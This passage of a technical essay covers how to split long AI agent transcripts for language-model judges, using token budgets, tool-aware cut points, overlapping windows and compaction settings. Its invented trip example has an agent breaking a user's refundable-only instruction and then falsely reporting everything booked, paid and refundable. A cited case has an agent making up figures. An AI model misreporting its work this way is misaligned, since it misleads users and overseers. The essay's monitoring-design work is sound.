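# Splitting long transcripts for language-model judges: cut points, overlapping windows and running notes

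## Why judges read long transcripts in pieces, and what a piece can lack

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a search engine, a booking service or a code interpreter. The transcript of a run records, in order, the user's messages, the model's messages, the tool calls and the tool results. Each numbered entry is a turn, so a tool call and its result make two turns. Developers need to know whether a run went well, but people can no longer read enough transcripts to tell them. *From Scores to Process Evidence*, a keynote at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes the transcripts of long agent evaluations as too large for consistent expert review. A second language model, called a judge, now does much of the reading. It receives the transcript with instructions on what to look for and returns a verdict, a score or a list of errors.

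Some judges answer broad questions about a run, while others must name the exact turn at which it went wrong. Both rely on the text they are given, which is often less than the full record. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) asked judges whether web-browsing agents had succeeded, caused unintended side effects or repeated themselves needlessly in 292 runs. The judges saw the goal, the list of steps with the agent's reasoning cut to 400 characters, and the final web page cut to 12,000 characters.

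Developers often split a long transcript into chunks, each a run of consecutive turns that the judge receives in one call. Neighbouring chunks that share some turns are called windows, and the number of shared turns is the overlap. Developers split a transcript because it exceeds the model's context limit (the most text it can take in at once, usually called its context window), or because it fits but the judge reads it less accurately than a short one. *SAFARI*, a system for finding faults in agent runs, cites both problems and calls the loss of accuracy "attention dilution".

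### Transcript lengths and context limits

*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the largest collection of long, human-annotated failures, with 1,140 failed runs from five sets of tasks. The runs have a mean length of 156.3 recorded steps and a median of 145. A step is roughly a turn, although the five sources record events at different levels of detail. The step count is also a poor guide to the amount of text. Runs from VitaBench, a set of customer-service tasks, average 55 steps and 23,000 characters, while runs from WebArena Verified, a set of web tasks, average 59 steps and 131,000 characters. Software repairs from SWE-bench Pro average 287 steps and 450,000 characters, which is around 110,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) at about four characters per token.

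*Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports median log sizes from 2,400 to 286,000 tokens across five collections of failed runs. The largest median is for the paper's own collection, MegaRCA-Mix, and includes test outputs and files from the agent's workspace as well as the transcript.

Context limits vary just as widely. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agents' memory, lists 32,768 tokens for Qwen3 32B, 200,000 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 400,000 for GPT-5.2 and just over a million for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some judges still have small limits. Two that Subramanian tested, d1-ultra and Microsoft Decision-1, accept only about 32,000 tokens. Both are decision models, which return probabilities for fixed questions without writing text, and developers like them because they are cheap.

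A median transcript therefore fits into the context window of most large models, but the longest transcripts do not. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) contains 148 agent runs in which human annotators marked 841 errors. In some runs the agent answers research questions from the GAIA benchmark, and in the others it fixes software bugs from SWE-bench. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) gave the complete runs to newer models. GPT-5.4's context window was too small for 6% of the GAIA runs and 22.6% of the SWE-bench runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's was too small for 8.5% and 29%.

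A developer who does not split such a transcript has to shorten it. *MemTrace* (2026), which traces errors in the memory systems of language models, kept only the latest 600,000 tokens of each log for its whole-log judge. The baseline in *AMA-Bench* keeps the beginning and the end and discards the middle. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) removes redundant tool output, then repeatedly trims the longest outputs that remain, starting with the least important steps, until the run meets a fixed budget. This trimming would probably preserve a short booking status but might remove a fare condition deep inside a long search result.

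Truncation seems to make judges less accurate. On three benchmarks, *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) found that judges were less accurate on prompts that needed truncating than on prompts that fit the context limit, and that the drop was smaller for models with larger limits. The long prompts may also have been harder, which could explain part of the gap.

### Accuracy when the text fits

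The starkest results concern older models. In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) studied reward models, which are similar to judges and score responses so that developers can train other models on the scores. Their test, Long-RewardBench, gives a model a question, a long context and two answers, and the model picks the better answer. They tested four models on contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. Below 1,000 tokens most did well, and one came close to 100% on questions about a single document. At 4,000 tokens all four fell below 50%, the score expected from guessing. One scored 0% on a reasoning task at 128,000 tokens. Poor judgement cannot be the whole explanation for that score, because guessing would have done better. Tang and colleagues also observed that models given long inputs often failed to answer in the required format.

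Subramanian ran newer models on a sample from the same benchmark. The table shows percentage accuracy on the 216 items short enough for the smallest judge, Kev-4B, a four-billion-parameter decision model.

| Judge | 4K tokens (59 items) | 8K (59) | 16K (48) | 32K (41) | 64K (9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 83.1 | 84.7 | 72.9 | 80.5 | 88.9 |
| GPT-5.6, reasoning | 84.7 | 84.7 | 77.1 | 80.5 | 77.8 |
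| Claude Opus 5.5, reasoning | 79.7 | 71.2 | 64.6 | 73.2 | 66.7 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 72.9 | 76.3 | 75.0 | 58.5 | 55.6 |
| Jev 1.14 (decision model) | 78.0 | 66.1 | 66.7 | 61.0 | 77.8 |
| Kev-4B (decision model) | 78.0 | 59.3 | 56.2 | 56.1 | 44.4 |

GPT-5.6 shows no steady decline. Haiku 5.5's score holds steady up to 16,000 tokens and then drops by 16 points, Opus 5.5's rises and falls, and Kev-4B's drops by almost 19 points between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. With only nine items in the last column, one item shifts a score by 11 points, so that column deserves little weight. The length at which a judge starts to fail thus depends heavily on the model, and a developer who picks a small judge to save money runs into the problem at much shorter lengths.

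Compared with choosing between two answers about a long document, the task set by Zhang and colleagues is closer to auditing an agent. The judge must name the earliest step that introduced the decisive error. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash read each complete log in one prompt, it found the exact step in 21.4% of runs with 10 to 63 steps, 6.2% of runs with 64 to 129, and 1.9% of runs with 221 to 728. Zhang and colleagues warn against attributing the drop to length alone, because the longer groups contain different tasks. Finding the right step is also harder among 300 steps than among 40, however well the judge reads. Even the human annotators chose the same step in only 40.3% of the pairs of annotations compared.

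Raj and colleagues suggest that judges fail on long logs because they settle on a plausible culprit early and leave later evidence unread. They tested this with judges that open files on demand. After the judge's first answer, one prompt told it to look for evidence it had not examined, and another told it only to reconsider. They compared F1 scores, which combine how many of a judge's findings are right with how many of the true cases it finds. On MegaRCA-Mix, Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 0.471 to 0.608 with the search instruction but only to 0.479 with the other, which fits the explanation. GPT-5.5 fits it less well, because it rose from 0.356 to 0.569 under either instruction. Given 50 runs and a split result, incomplete reading looks like a real cause of error, though probably not the only one.

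Madvil and colleagues report the largest gain from reading in parts. Their framework assesses each model call and tool call separately, then assesses the agent as a whole. With this framework, GPT-5.4 correctly located 82.3% of the errors it reported on the GAIA runs, compared with 29.2% when it read each run in one go. On the SWE-bench runs, the figures were 86% and 7%. These results need some discounting because the team works at Deepchecks, which sells evaluation tools, and because the framework differs from the single reading in more than the size of the pieces. It also uses several specialised questions, can draw on neighbouring calls, and has another model translate its findings into the benchmark's categories.

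### The case for reading the whole transcript

One serious argument against splitting is that better models are removing the problem it works around. Context limits have reached a million tokens, most of the transcripts above fit comfortably, and GPT-5.6 showed no clear decline up to 64,000 tokens. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) compared judges' accuracy with the length of the text they evaluated across six datasets. It concluded that the relationship varies by dataset, and on one dataset some judges did better on the longer texts. The study varied the length of the output being graded, not the length of an agent's history, but it is evidence against a general rule that longer texts are judged less accurately.

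Splitting a transcript without changing anything else can also make a judge less accurate. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on all 1,140 runs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash found the exact faulty step 7.6% of the time when it read the whole log, 5.3% when it scanned the log step by step, and 3.4% when it repeatedly halved the log. Reading the whole log also worked best for a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 17% that way on a subset of 200 runs, compared with 13% for scanning and 15.5% for halving.

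The best method in that comparison, Zhang and colleagues' own RCTA, did split the log. It summarises segments, uses the summaries to pick out suspicious steps, and then gives a final judge the original text of those steps, along with earlier instructions that one agent gave another. It scored 24.1% on the full set and 30% with GPT-5.6 Sol on the subset. Removing any one component lowered the score, but none of the drops was statistically significant, so the experiment does not show which components contributed to the score. The comparison also did not control for the amount of computation.

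On this evidence, a developer with a strong judge and transcripts below about 64,000 tokens has little reason to split them, and should at least test a single full reading first. VitaBench compares windows with full transcripts in this way. The argument for a single reading is much weaker for cheap judges, and about a quarter of software runs exceed the context limit, so a judge can't read them whole. When a transcript has to be split, the quality of the judgment depends on what each piece leaves out.

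### What a piece can lack

The following invented 60-turn transcript illustrates these losses. An agent is arranging a trip, and seven turns matter.

| Turn | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 | The user asks for refundable bookings only. |
| 20 | The agent calls the hotel booking tool. |
| 21 | The tool returns "created, unpaid". |
| 33 | The agent reserves a refundable train seat. |
| 44 | The agent cancels the train seat. |
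| 47 | The agent buys a non-refundable fare. |
| 59 | The agent tells the user that everything is booked, paid and refundable. |

No turn contains a payment for the hotel. A judge with the full transcript should therefore report that the agent broke the user's instruction at turn 47, and that its message at turn 59 is false because the hotel is unpaid and the fare is not refundable.

Suppose one chunk ends at turn 20 and the next begins at turn 21. The judge of the earlier chunk sees a booking request with no outcome, and may mark it as incomplete or assume it worked. The judge of the later chunk sees that something is "created, unpaid" but not the request that identifies it as the hotel. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026), whose STITCH system assesses agent runs in batches, warns that fixed-length chunks separate actions from their results like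 this and lead judges to invent facts or penalise the agent wrongly. This loss is the easiest to prevent, because the splitting software can be set not to cut between a call and its result.

A piece can also lack an early constraint, which is a requirement that appears near the start and still binds the agent much later. The user's request at turn 2 is an example, and moving a cut by a turn or two won't bring it into the piece that contains turn 47. Agents have the same problem when they discard their own history to save space. *REDSearcher* (2026), which describes an agent for long web searches, notes that an agent can lose track of constraints when earlier steps are dropped. A judge can easily overlook a violation in this case, because without the instruction the purchase looks like any other.

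Tool state is whatever earlier tool calls have made true, such as an open booking, an edited file or an unpaid order. It is harder to recover than an early constraint, which a developer can copy from a single turn, because it builds up and changes over many turns. In the example, the train reservation is open after turn 33 and gone after turn 44, and the state before turn 59 is an unpaid hotel, a cancelled train seat and a non-refundable fare. Tool state also depends partly on what did not happen. To establish that the hotel is still unpaid, a judge needs the result at turn 21 and confirmation that turns 22 to 58 contain no payment.

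Madvil and colleagues describe a real run in which an agent had to find two figures in an online video and ended up making them up. Judging each call separately exposed the invented answer and a badly formed tool call, but it missed the agent's poor retrieval and its repeated failure to adapt after errors. A judge can recognize a repeated call only if it has some record of the earlier ones. Judges can also fail when they see every step. In Subramanian's test of web agents, the general-purpose judges had the complete (if trimmed) list of steps, but their F1 scores for detecting side effects ranged only from 27% to 34%, on a sample with just 19 positive cases.

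A judge that sees only turns 41 to 50 of the invented trip reads that the agent cancelled a train seat and then bought a non-refundable fare. Nothing in those turns suggests that the user minds, so the judge naturally concludes that the agent changed its travel plans and completed the purchase. It passes the chunk, even though the chunk contains the turn where the agent broke its instruction. A stricter judge might instead flag the cancellation because it finds no reservation to cancel. That would be a false alarm about a legitimate call, and the judge would still pass the bad purchase.

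A judge that sees only turns 57 to 60 has even less information, just a confident closing message and no evidence against it. If it is instructed to look for contradictions, it finds none and passes the run. If it is instructed to require proof of every claim, it rejects all three (booked, paid and refundable), even though the first is true, because it can't distinguish that claim from the other two.

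Combining the verdicts afterwards does not fix this. By default, the framework of Madvil and colleagues fails a run if any part of it fails, which is sensible when at least one judge has detected the problem. Here the judges of turns 41 to 50 and 57 to 60 can both reasonably pass the turns they were given, and the run then passes too.

In real runs, an error and its consequences are often further apart than they are in this one. In the collection of Zhang and colleagues, the decisive error came a median of 48 steps before the end, and in 28.4% of runs more than 100 steps followed it. A judge that read only the last 48 steps would miss the decisive error in about half of the runs. In one of those runs, also about a trip, the agent responsible for accommodation recorded nightly prices as the total for two nights. Later checks corrected a separate mistake in the food and activity budget but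 left the lodging total unchanged. A judge that began reading at those checks would see the budget being corrected but not the step that made the lodging total wrong.

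## Where to cut: token counts, turns or tool calls

Splitting software that counts tokens can cut in the middle of a message. Software that counts messages cuts only between turns, but it can still separate the hotel booking call at turn 20 from its result at turn 21. Software that also tracks tool calls can keep the call and its result together.

### Token budgets

A token budget makes every chunk fit into the judge's context window. Nautiyal, Bhatt and Nautiyal (2026), in *ChunkRank*, describe a Python library that works out the budget from the model's name. It looks up the model's context window, subtracts a reserve for the prompt and the answer, and uses the remainder as the budget B. Developers can also set a smaller budget by hand. The library then splits the text in five steps:

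1. Take a slice of 4B characters from the current position, on the assumption that a token averages four characters.
2. Count the slice's tokens with the model's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens.
3. If the count is within B, keep the slice as a chunk.
4. If the count is above B, run a binary search for the longest slice that fits. Count the tokens up to the midpoint of the range, continue in the upper half if they fit and in the lower half if they don't, and repeat until one cut position remains.
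5. Move to the end of the chunk, step back if the developer has set an overlap, and start again.

For a budget of 6,000 tokens, the first slice has 24,000 characters. Each count halves the range, so the search needs at most about 15 counts.

Nautiyal and colleagues used this budget to test the library on 500 long documents. They compared it with two other splitters, including the one in LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building applications on language models.

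| Splitter | Chunks over budget | Average share of budget used | Largest chunk (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain, four characters per token | 0.64% | 75.0% | 7,375 |
| LangChain, lower character limit | 0% | 39.3% | 4,559 |
| LangChain, tokenizer chosen by hand | 0% | 84.5% | 5,979 |
| ChunkRank | 0% | 75.9% | 6,000 |

Counting characters is therefore either unsafe or wasteful, and counting tokens fixes both problems. Nautiyal and colleagues call ChunkRank's lower use of the budget a deliberate safety margin. The lower use probably also follows from step 3, because the algorithm shortens a slice that is too long but never extends one that is too short. An English sample in the same paper averaged 5.15 characters per token, and at that rate a slice of 4B characters leaves about a fifth of the budget unused.

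The guarantee depends on an accurate token count. For 41 of its 90 models, ChunkRank substitutes one of OpenAI's tokenizers for the model's own, and on an English document this gave counts up to 11.3% too low. With a budget of 128,000 tokens, that error is about 14,000 tokens, while the default reserve is at most about 1,000. Rough estimates from character counts are off by much more in other languages. A slice sized for 6,000 tokens of English holds about 20,000 tokens of Japanese. A developer whose judge has a private tokenizer should leave a wide margin.

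ChunkRank's default method ignores the text's content, including sentence boundaries. In the invented transcript, it could end a chunk halfway through turn 21, so one judge reads "created" and the next reads "unpaid". The first judge would have apparent proof that the booking succeeded, which is worse than having no result.

### Complete messages and speaker turns

Inspect Scout, a tool for analysing agent transcripts, builds its segments from whole messages. According to Meridian Labs' *Scanner Tools*, Scout fills each segment to at most 80% of the judge's available context. The judge scans each segment independently with the same prompt. Message numbers continue from one segment to the next, so a citation of message 47 refers to message 47 of the full transcript. Scout then combines the answers. For a yes-or-no question, for example, a developer can have it return "yes" if any segment's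 answer was yes. Meridian Labs (2026) added this automatic splitting in March 2026.

The unused 20% allows for errors in the token count. Even if the count were 11.3% too low, a full segment would take up about 90% of the context, leaving some room for the prompt and the answer.

Because the limit is a percentage, segments grow with the judge's context window. A judge with a window of 200,000 tokens can receive up to 160,000 in one segment, and a judge with a million can receive up to 800,000. Scout's default therefore handles transcripts that don't fit in the window, but it doesn't help judges that read long text less accurately than short text. A developer using a small judge such as the decision model Kev-4B should override the context size, which Scout allows.

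Meridian Labs does not document any rule in Scout that keeps a tool call in the same segment as its result, so developers should check their segments for split pairs.

In *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE*, Kirstein, Kumar and colleagues (2025) built FRAME, which extracts facts from a meeting transcript and writes a summary from them. FRAME estimates the length of the text with the tokenizer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. It varies the size of its chunks so that each one ends at a complete speaker turn and fits within the context limit of the model processing it. That model also has access to the previous chunk. The GPT-2 estimate is crude but adequate for English, since Nautiyal and colleagues found that its count differed by only 0.3% from that of the newer OpenAI tokenizer.

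FRAME split meetings because the version of GPT-4o that Kirstein and colleagues used could write only 4,000 tokens at a time, and the list of facts from a long meeting could exceed that. A judge that must list every error in a long transcript can run into the same output limit, even when the whole transcript fits into its context window.

Cutting only between complete speaker turns is sensible for meetings because it never interrupts a speaker. In an agent's transcript, however, it can separate a tool call from its result. The hotel call at turn 20 and its result at turn 21 are each complete turns, so FRAME's rule would allow a cut between them.

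### Cutting around tool calls

STITCH, the batch assessment system in *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs*, adds the missing condition. It marks each step of a run as safe or unsafe to cut after. A step is safe when a tool has just returned its result or a new user instruction has arrived, and unsafe while a tool call is pending. The rule also has a minimum chunk length, L_min, and a maximum, L_max, both measured in steps. It places the next cut as follows:

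next cut = min(S ∪ {last cut + L_max})

Here S is the set of safe steps at least L_min steps after the last cut. The rule cuts at the first safe step once the chunk has reached its minimum length, or at L_max if there is no safe step by then.

Suppose the last cut in the invented transcript came after turn 10, with L_min set to 10 and L_max to 12.

| Turn | Turns since the last cut | Situation | Decision |
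|---|---|---|---|
| 11 to 19 | 1 to 9 | The chunk is below the minimum length. | Continue |
| 20 | 10 | The hotel call has no result yet. | Continue |
| 21 | 11 | The result has arrived. | Cut |
| 22 | 12 | The rule would force a cut here. | Not reached |

The chunk runs from turn 11 to turn 21 and contains both the hotel call and "created, unpaid". A fixed length of 10 turns would have ended it at turn 20.

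STITCH's rule cuts at the earliest safe point, which keeps chunks close to L_min. If every later candidate is safe, the rule divides the 60 turns into six chunks, with cuts after turns 10, 21, 31, 41 and 51. A rule that cut at the latest safe point within L_max would produce five chunks of 12 turns.

The difference grows when the limits are further apart. With L_max at 30, the earliest-point rule still produces six chunks, but the latest-point rule produces two, again assuming a safe point at the cut. The second of the two contains the train reservation at turn 33, its cancellation at turn 44, the non-refundable purchase at turn 47 and the closing message at turn 59. A judge given that chunk could see that "everything is refundable" is false, even without the user's request. The latest safe point is the better default for a judge that handles long text well, but a weaker judge may need the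 shorter chunks.

A forced cut can still separate a tool call from its result. If L_max were 10 instead of 12, the rule would have to cut after turn 20, while the hotel call was pending. It is better to go back and cut at the last safe point, which is turn 19 if no earlier call is pending, and accept a chunk slightly shorter than L_min.

Another weakness is that the limits count steps, while the judge's context window is measured in tokens. In Zhang and colleagues' collection, twelve steps average roughly 27,000 characters in the WebArena Verified runs and 5,000 in the VitaBench runs, so L_max alone can't ensure that a chunk fits. A practical splitter would add turns until the next one would exceed the token budget, then cut at the latest safe point.

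Cutting just before a user's message keeps the message in the same chunk as the agent's response. In STITCH's notation, a chunk includes the step at which it ends, so if a new user instruction counts as a safe point, a literal implementation could end one chunk with the instruction and start the next with the response.

### Parallel calls and oversized results

Many agents can send several tool calls before any result comes back. In a variant of the example, the agent calls the hotel tool at turn 20 and a train search at turn 21, and the results arrive at turns 22 and 23. The result at turn 22 suggests a safe point there, but the pending train search rules it out. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* does not discuss this case. With the last cut at turn 10 and L_max at 12, the rule would force a cut at turn 22 either way and separate the train search from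 its result.

The splitter can handle parallel calls by keeping a list of open calls. It adds each call's identifier when the agent makes the call, removes it when the matching result arrives, and treats a point as safe to cut only when the list is empty. It needs identifiers because results can come back in a different order from the calls. Scout includes a function that maps each identifier to the message containing the call, which would make the list easy to build.

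Some calls never return, for instance because the tool crashed. Such a call would stay on the list and make every later cut point unsafe, so the splitter also needs a rule for removing it. It can reasonably do this at the next user message.

Large tool results are a more common problem. *AgentBrew* (2026), which trains agents on records of real tool use, reports that these records often exceed 100,000 tokens because a single call can return a full page from the note-taking program Notion or a long database result. *Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction* (2025) breaks down the tokens in agent transcripts and finds 30,400 in tool results (about 63% of the total), 13,700 in the agent's messages and 4,400 in system and user messages. Tool calls can be long too, because a call that writes a file may contain the whole file. Arguments to tool calls made up 11,900 of the 13,700 tokens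 in the agent's messages.

If a tool result is larger than the budget, the call and its result cannot fit in one chunk, so the splitter has to break up the result. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (2026), which uses a judge to label passages of models' reasoning, splits paragraphs of more than 700 characters at line breaks, then splits very long lines at the ends of sentences. The same order would suit tool results, with a cut at the exact token limit as the last resort.

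The splitter should cut a long structured result between records. If the agent's fare search returns a long list, for example, cutting between fares keeps each price with its refund condition. The splitter should also number the parts and copy the original call above each one, so that every judge can tell what the agent searched for.

### Sub-agents

An agent can delegate part of its task to a sub-agent, which has its own messages and tool calls. To the main agent, the delegation is a tool call that stays open until the sub-agent reports back. Suppose turn 20 had started a hotel-booking sub-agent whose 30 turns were logged between the call and the report. With a single list of open calls, none of those turns would be a safe point. After a cut at turn 10, an L_max of 12 would force cuts at turns 22, 34 and 46, regardless of what the sub-agent was doing.

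It is better to split the sub-agent's run as a separate transcript with its own list of open calls. Scout can do this when the log includes a timeline, which arranges the run as a tree of spans, such as one for each agent. According to Meridian Labs, Scout splits each span separately. The depth setting controls how many levels of the tree Scout reads. In May 2026, Meridian Labs changed this setting to count only levels of agents and similar components, so a configuration written before then may now cover different sub-agents.

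Scout combines answers only from segments of the same span. It keeps verdicts on different spans separate, so the developer has to decide what a failed sub-agent means for the whole run.

Splitting by agent also creates another point where the user's instruction can be lost. If the main agent delegated the fare purchase without mentioning refunds, the sub-agent's transcript would show a competent purchase, and the mistake would be in the main agent's transcript, where it delegated the task. If the main agent did pass on the condition, the mistake would be the sub-agent's. A judge needs the text of the delegation to tell these cases apart, so both agents' chunks should include it, along with the sub-agent's final report.

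### Transcripts after compaction

Some transcripts have lost material before anyone splits them. Long-running agents often use compaction, which replaces older messages with a summary or a trimmed version so that the agent can keep working within its own context limit. UK AISI's *Compaction* documents how this works in Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework for testing AI systems. By default, compaction starts when the agent's input reaches 90% of its context window. Developers can choose among several methods:

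- Native compaction uses the model provider's own service to compress the conversation.
- Summary compaction replaces the history with a summary but keeps the system messages and the original input.
- Edit compaction removes older reasoning and older tool results.
- Trim compaction keeps a set share of the messages, 80% by default, and always keeps the system messages and the original input.

An automatic setting tries native compaction first and uses a summary if the provider doesn't support it.

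Edit compaction can cause the same damage as a bad cut. By default it keeps the results of the three most recent tool calls and removes older results, but leaves the older calls in place. If it ran at turn 50 of the invented transcript, it would remove the result of the hotel booking at turn 20, because at least three calls (at turns 33, 44 and 47) came later. The agent's input would still contain the booking call but not its result, "created, unpaid". A judge reading that version could not tell whether the booking succeeded, wherever the developer cut the transcript. A splitter that tracks open calls might also treat the hotel call as pending for the rest of the run.

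UK AISI notes that compaction changes only the model's input and that Inspect's agents keep the full history. Scout's compaction option determines how much of that history reaches the judge. The default, "all", merges the messages from before and after each compaction. Setting it to "last" keeps only the messages in the agent's final model call, and setting it to a number keeps that many of the most recent stretches between compactions.

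The choice between "all" and "last" depends on the question. The judge needs "all" to decide whether the closing message at turn 59 is true, because the evidence about the hotel may be missing from the agent's final input. For deciding whether the agent knew the message was false, "last" is more useful. If "created, unpaid" had disappeared from the agent's input by turn 59, the false statement about payment looks more like forgetting than deception. A developer who wants to answer both questions should run the judge twice, once with each setting.

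Other systems may not keep the full history. The agent in *AgentBrew* works from the three most recent steps in full and a summary of under 500 words for each earlier step. If a developer saved only the agent's final input, the judge would have only three steps in full. Developers should therefore save every message and tool result as it occurs, before any compaction.

### Evidence for one rule over another

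No published experiment appears to compare cut rules for a judge with chunk size, prompt and model held fixed. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* does not compare STITCH's safe points with fixed-length cuts, and gives no values for L_min or L_max. It evaluates agents trained on the data STITCH selected, not the accuracy of STITCH's judgments. The case for safe cut points therefore rests mainly on the reasoning that a judge can't assess a tool call without its result.

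Chunk size has received more attention. In a pilot for *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, the judge repeated itself until it ran out of output tokens in 83% of its responses to 6,000-token segments, compared with 7% at 2,000 tokens. *Traj-CoA* (2025), which predicts lung cancer risk from patients' records, tested chunks of 2,000 to 16,000 tokens while keeping the total at 80,000, and 8,000 worked best. Since chunk size can affect results, and a rule that waits for a safe point makes some chunks longer, a fair comparison of cut rules has to match the average chunk size.

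The closest test of where to cut comes from training models rather than judging transcripts. In *Knowing When to Ask*, Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026) trained small models to use search and calculation tools. A component called a critic estimated the chance of a correct final answer at several points in each run, and the training method rewarded or penalised the steps between those points according to how the estimate changed. They compared placing the same number of points at tool events, at line breaks and at random positions. The model trained with points at tool events averaged 48.0 across five question sets, compared with 43.6 for line breaks and 42.2 for random positions.

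Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that part of that gap arises because the points at tool events also let the critic assess the agent's search separately from its use of the results, which the other placements did not. When they kept the points at tool events but removed this separation, the average was 46.0, still 2.4 points above the score for line breaks, so following tool events seems to help by itself.

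This is modest support for tool-aware cuts in a judge. The critic assessed the run's context up to each point, so moving a point did not hide an earlier instruction or call. The effect could be larger for a judge that receives one chunk at a time, because a badly placed cut hides text from it. It could be smaller for a strong judge that can work out from the next few turns what an unlabelled result refers to.

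Semantic chunking cuts where the subject changes. It is common in retrieval, where a system searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question. One version asks a language model to mark the changes of topic. *Chunking Strategies for Multimodal AI Systems* (2025) says this version produces coherent chunks and improves retrieval, but warns that it is expensive and that vague instructions lead to inconsistent cuts. ChunkRank, by Nautiyal and colleagues, offers a cheaper version that groups sentences by a numerical measure of similarity in meaning and then applies the token budget. Their published tests use only ChunkRank's default method, so they do not show whether the semantic version works better.

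Success in retrieval would only partly carry over to judges. A chunk about a single topic is easier for a search system to find, but a judge that reads every chunk doesn't need to search. It needs the evidence for a verdict to be in one chunk, and that evidence often concerns different subjects. A semantic splitter might well cut between turns 20 and 21, because a short status such as "created, unpaid" has little in common with a detailed hotel request. The request for refundable bookings at turn 2 and the non-refundable purchase at turn 47 are closely related in meaning, but a chunk contains only consecutive turns, so one that held both would also have to hold the 44 turns between them.

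Nautiyal and colleagues tested how well Claude Haiku 4.5 answered questions from separate chunks and from the whole document. When a single passage contained the answer, it did about as well with chunks as with the whole document (36% and 35% correct on one dataset, 59% and 57% on another). When questions required facts from several passages, it answered 34.6% correctly from chunks and 55.1% from the whole document. The size of that gap may not apply elsewhere, because the multi-passage test used only 136 questions and very small chunks of 256 tokens. But checking the agent's claim at turn 59 is similar to answering those multi-passage questions, because the evidence is spread across the transcript.

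## Overlapping windows: what they repair and what they cost

A developer can also preserve links between nearby turns by letting neighbouring chunks overlap. If one window covers turns 1 to 10 and the next covers turns 9 to 18, a tool call at turn 10 and its result at turn 11 appear together in the second window. *Chunking Strategies for Multimodal AI Systems* describes overlap as useful for retrieval, because a search is more likely to find a passage that crosses a boundary, but notes that it requires extra storage and computation. Overlap creates another problem in judging, because two judges grade the shared turns and their verdicts may conflict.

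### The arithmetic of overlap

Let w be the number of turns in a window and d the overlap. The stride, w − d, is the distance between the starts of neighbouring windows. The first window covers w turns and each later one adds w − d new turns, so a transcript of N turns needs

number of windows = ⌈(N − d) / (w − d)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. Every join between two windows repeats d turns. With n windows, the judge therefore reads N + (n − 1)d turns in total. In a long transcript this comes to about w/(w − d) readings per turn.

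In return, every span of up to d + 1 consecutive turns appears whole in at least one window. Windows start every w − d turns, so the last window to start at or before the span's first turn starts at most w − d − 1 turns before it. That leaves at least d + 1 turns in the window, counting the span's first turn. An overlap of one turn is therefore enough to keep a tool call in the same window as a result that directly follows it.

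Longer spans depend on luck. A span of s turns, where s is more than d + 1 but no more than w, can start at any of w − d positions relative to the windows, and it fits from w − s + 1 of them. If all positions are equally likely, the share of spans that no window contains whole is

share broken = (s − 1 − d) / (w − d)

No window can hold a span longer than w, whatever the overlap. The table applies these formulas to 60 turns and windows of 10.

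| Overlap | Windows | Turns read | Longest span always whole | 5-turn spans broken | 8-turn spans broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 60 | 1 turn | 40% | 70% |
| 2 | 8 | 74 | 3 turns | 25% | 62.5% |
| 5 | 11 | 110 | 6 turns | 0% | 40% |
| 8 | 26 | 260 | 9 turns | 0% | 0% |

The first few shared turns add little reading, but the amount rises steeply as the overlap approaches the window length. Going from five shared turns to eight more than doubles the reading and extends the guarantee by only three turns. It also raises the number of calls from 11 to 26, and every call repeats the judge's instructions.

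Longer windows give the same protection with less rereading. An overlap of four turns keeps every 5-turn span whole in at least one window, which takes 96 turn-readings with 10-turn windows and 72 with 20-turn windows. A developer whose judge handles longer text well should therefore lengthen the windows before increasing the overlap.

These counts don't reflect the length of each turn. A shared turn can be a very long tool result, so the token budget has to include the overlap.

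### Nearby links and distant ones

Windows of 10 turns with an overlap of two, which VitaBench also uses, divide the invented transcript into eight windows: 1–10, 9–18, 17–26, 25–34, 33–42, 41–50, 49–58 and 57–60. Window 17–26 contains both the hotel call at turn 20 and its result at turn 21, which fixed chunks of 10 turns would separate.

Safe cut points would keep those two turns together without any repeated reading. Overlap is more useful for links between nearby turns that the splitter doesn't track, such as between an error message and the agent's second attempt, or between a mistake and the user's complaint about it two turns later.

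The user's request for refundable bookings at turn 2 and the non-refundable purchase at turn 47 never appear in the same window. The request is in window 1–10 and the purchase is in window 41–50. Overlap can guarantee that two turns this far apart share a window only if d is at least 45, which requires windows of at least 46 turns. With 46-turn windows, the stride is one turn, and the judge reads 15 windows, or 690 turns in total, to cover a 60-turn transcript.

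A 50-turn window would contain both the user's request and the turn where the agent breaks it, even with a small overlap, but only because the window is long and the request comes so early. If the user had made the request at turn 12 and the agent had broken it at turn 57, 50-turn windows that overlap by two turns would separate them again.

The closing message at turn 59 is even harder to check. A judge needs to see 39 consecutive turns to check it against the hotel result at turn 21, and 58 to check it against the user's request. An overlap large enough to guarantee either span would make each window cover most of the transcript. Overlap therefore repairs breaks between nearby turns, but early constraints and long-lived tool state have to reach the later judges some other way.

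### Two verdicts on the same turn

With an overlap of two, 14 of the 60 turns appear in two windows. One of them is turn 33, where the agent reserves a train seat. If the judges of windows 25–34 and 33–42 each list the bookings they find, the combined list includes that seat twice. Software can remove such duplicates by matching the turn number and the type of finding.

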